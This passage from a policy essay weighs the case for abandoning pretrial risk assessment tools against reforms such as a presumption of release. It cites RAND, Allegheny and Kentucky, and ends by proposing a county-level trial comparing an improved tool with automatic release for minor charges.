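The other response is to stop using the tools. Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that the tools are built from biased data, cannot accurately predict flight or violent crime, and label people as risky who will probably succeed on release. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) reports that a growing number of advocates want the tools to play no part in pretrial decisions. If courts do keep them, these advocates want their role sharply limited. Koepke's *Amicus brief on risk assessment instruments in Pennsylvania*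 used similar arguments to urge the state's supreme court not to order a pretrial tool for Philadelphia.

Drawing on their fieldwork, Pruss and Riley both favour reforms that don't depend on an official believing a risk score. Pruss would prefer measures such as ending cash bail and releasing elderly prisoners. Riley suggests a presumption of release before trial, support services that don't report to the courts, and programmes that send people to mental health or addiction treatment instead of arresting them. RAND (2024) reports that judges frequently ignore the tools' recommendations and that the tools have done little to reduce cash bail or detention, which lends some support to the complaint about results.

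Biased or inconsistent judgement would remain if the tool were removed, which weakens this argument. Allegheny's racial gap in investigations was about the same before the county introduced the tool, and the judges whom Kleinberg and colleagues studied made predictable mistakes without a score. A presumption of release can also fail if judges are free to find exceptions, as New Jersey's experience with gun charges suggests. Kentucky's automatic release for certain minor charges avoids this problem but still depends on a score.

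The case for abandoning the tools is stronger for bail than for child welfare hotlines. A legislature can decide that nobody should go to jail before trial for shoplifting, and then officials don't need to predict anything in those cases. Someone still has to judge which of Allegheny's 80 daily reports concern a child in danger, because no law can settle that in advance, and a score helped with this kind of choice in Larimer. A state could test the two approaches to bail by giving some counties an improved tool and others a rule of automatic release for minor charges, then comparing days in jail, missed court dates and new arrests.
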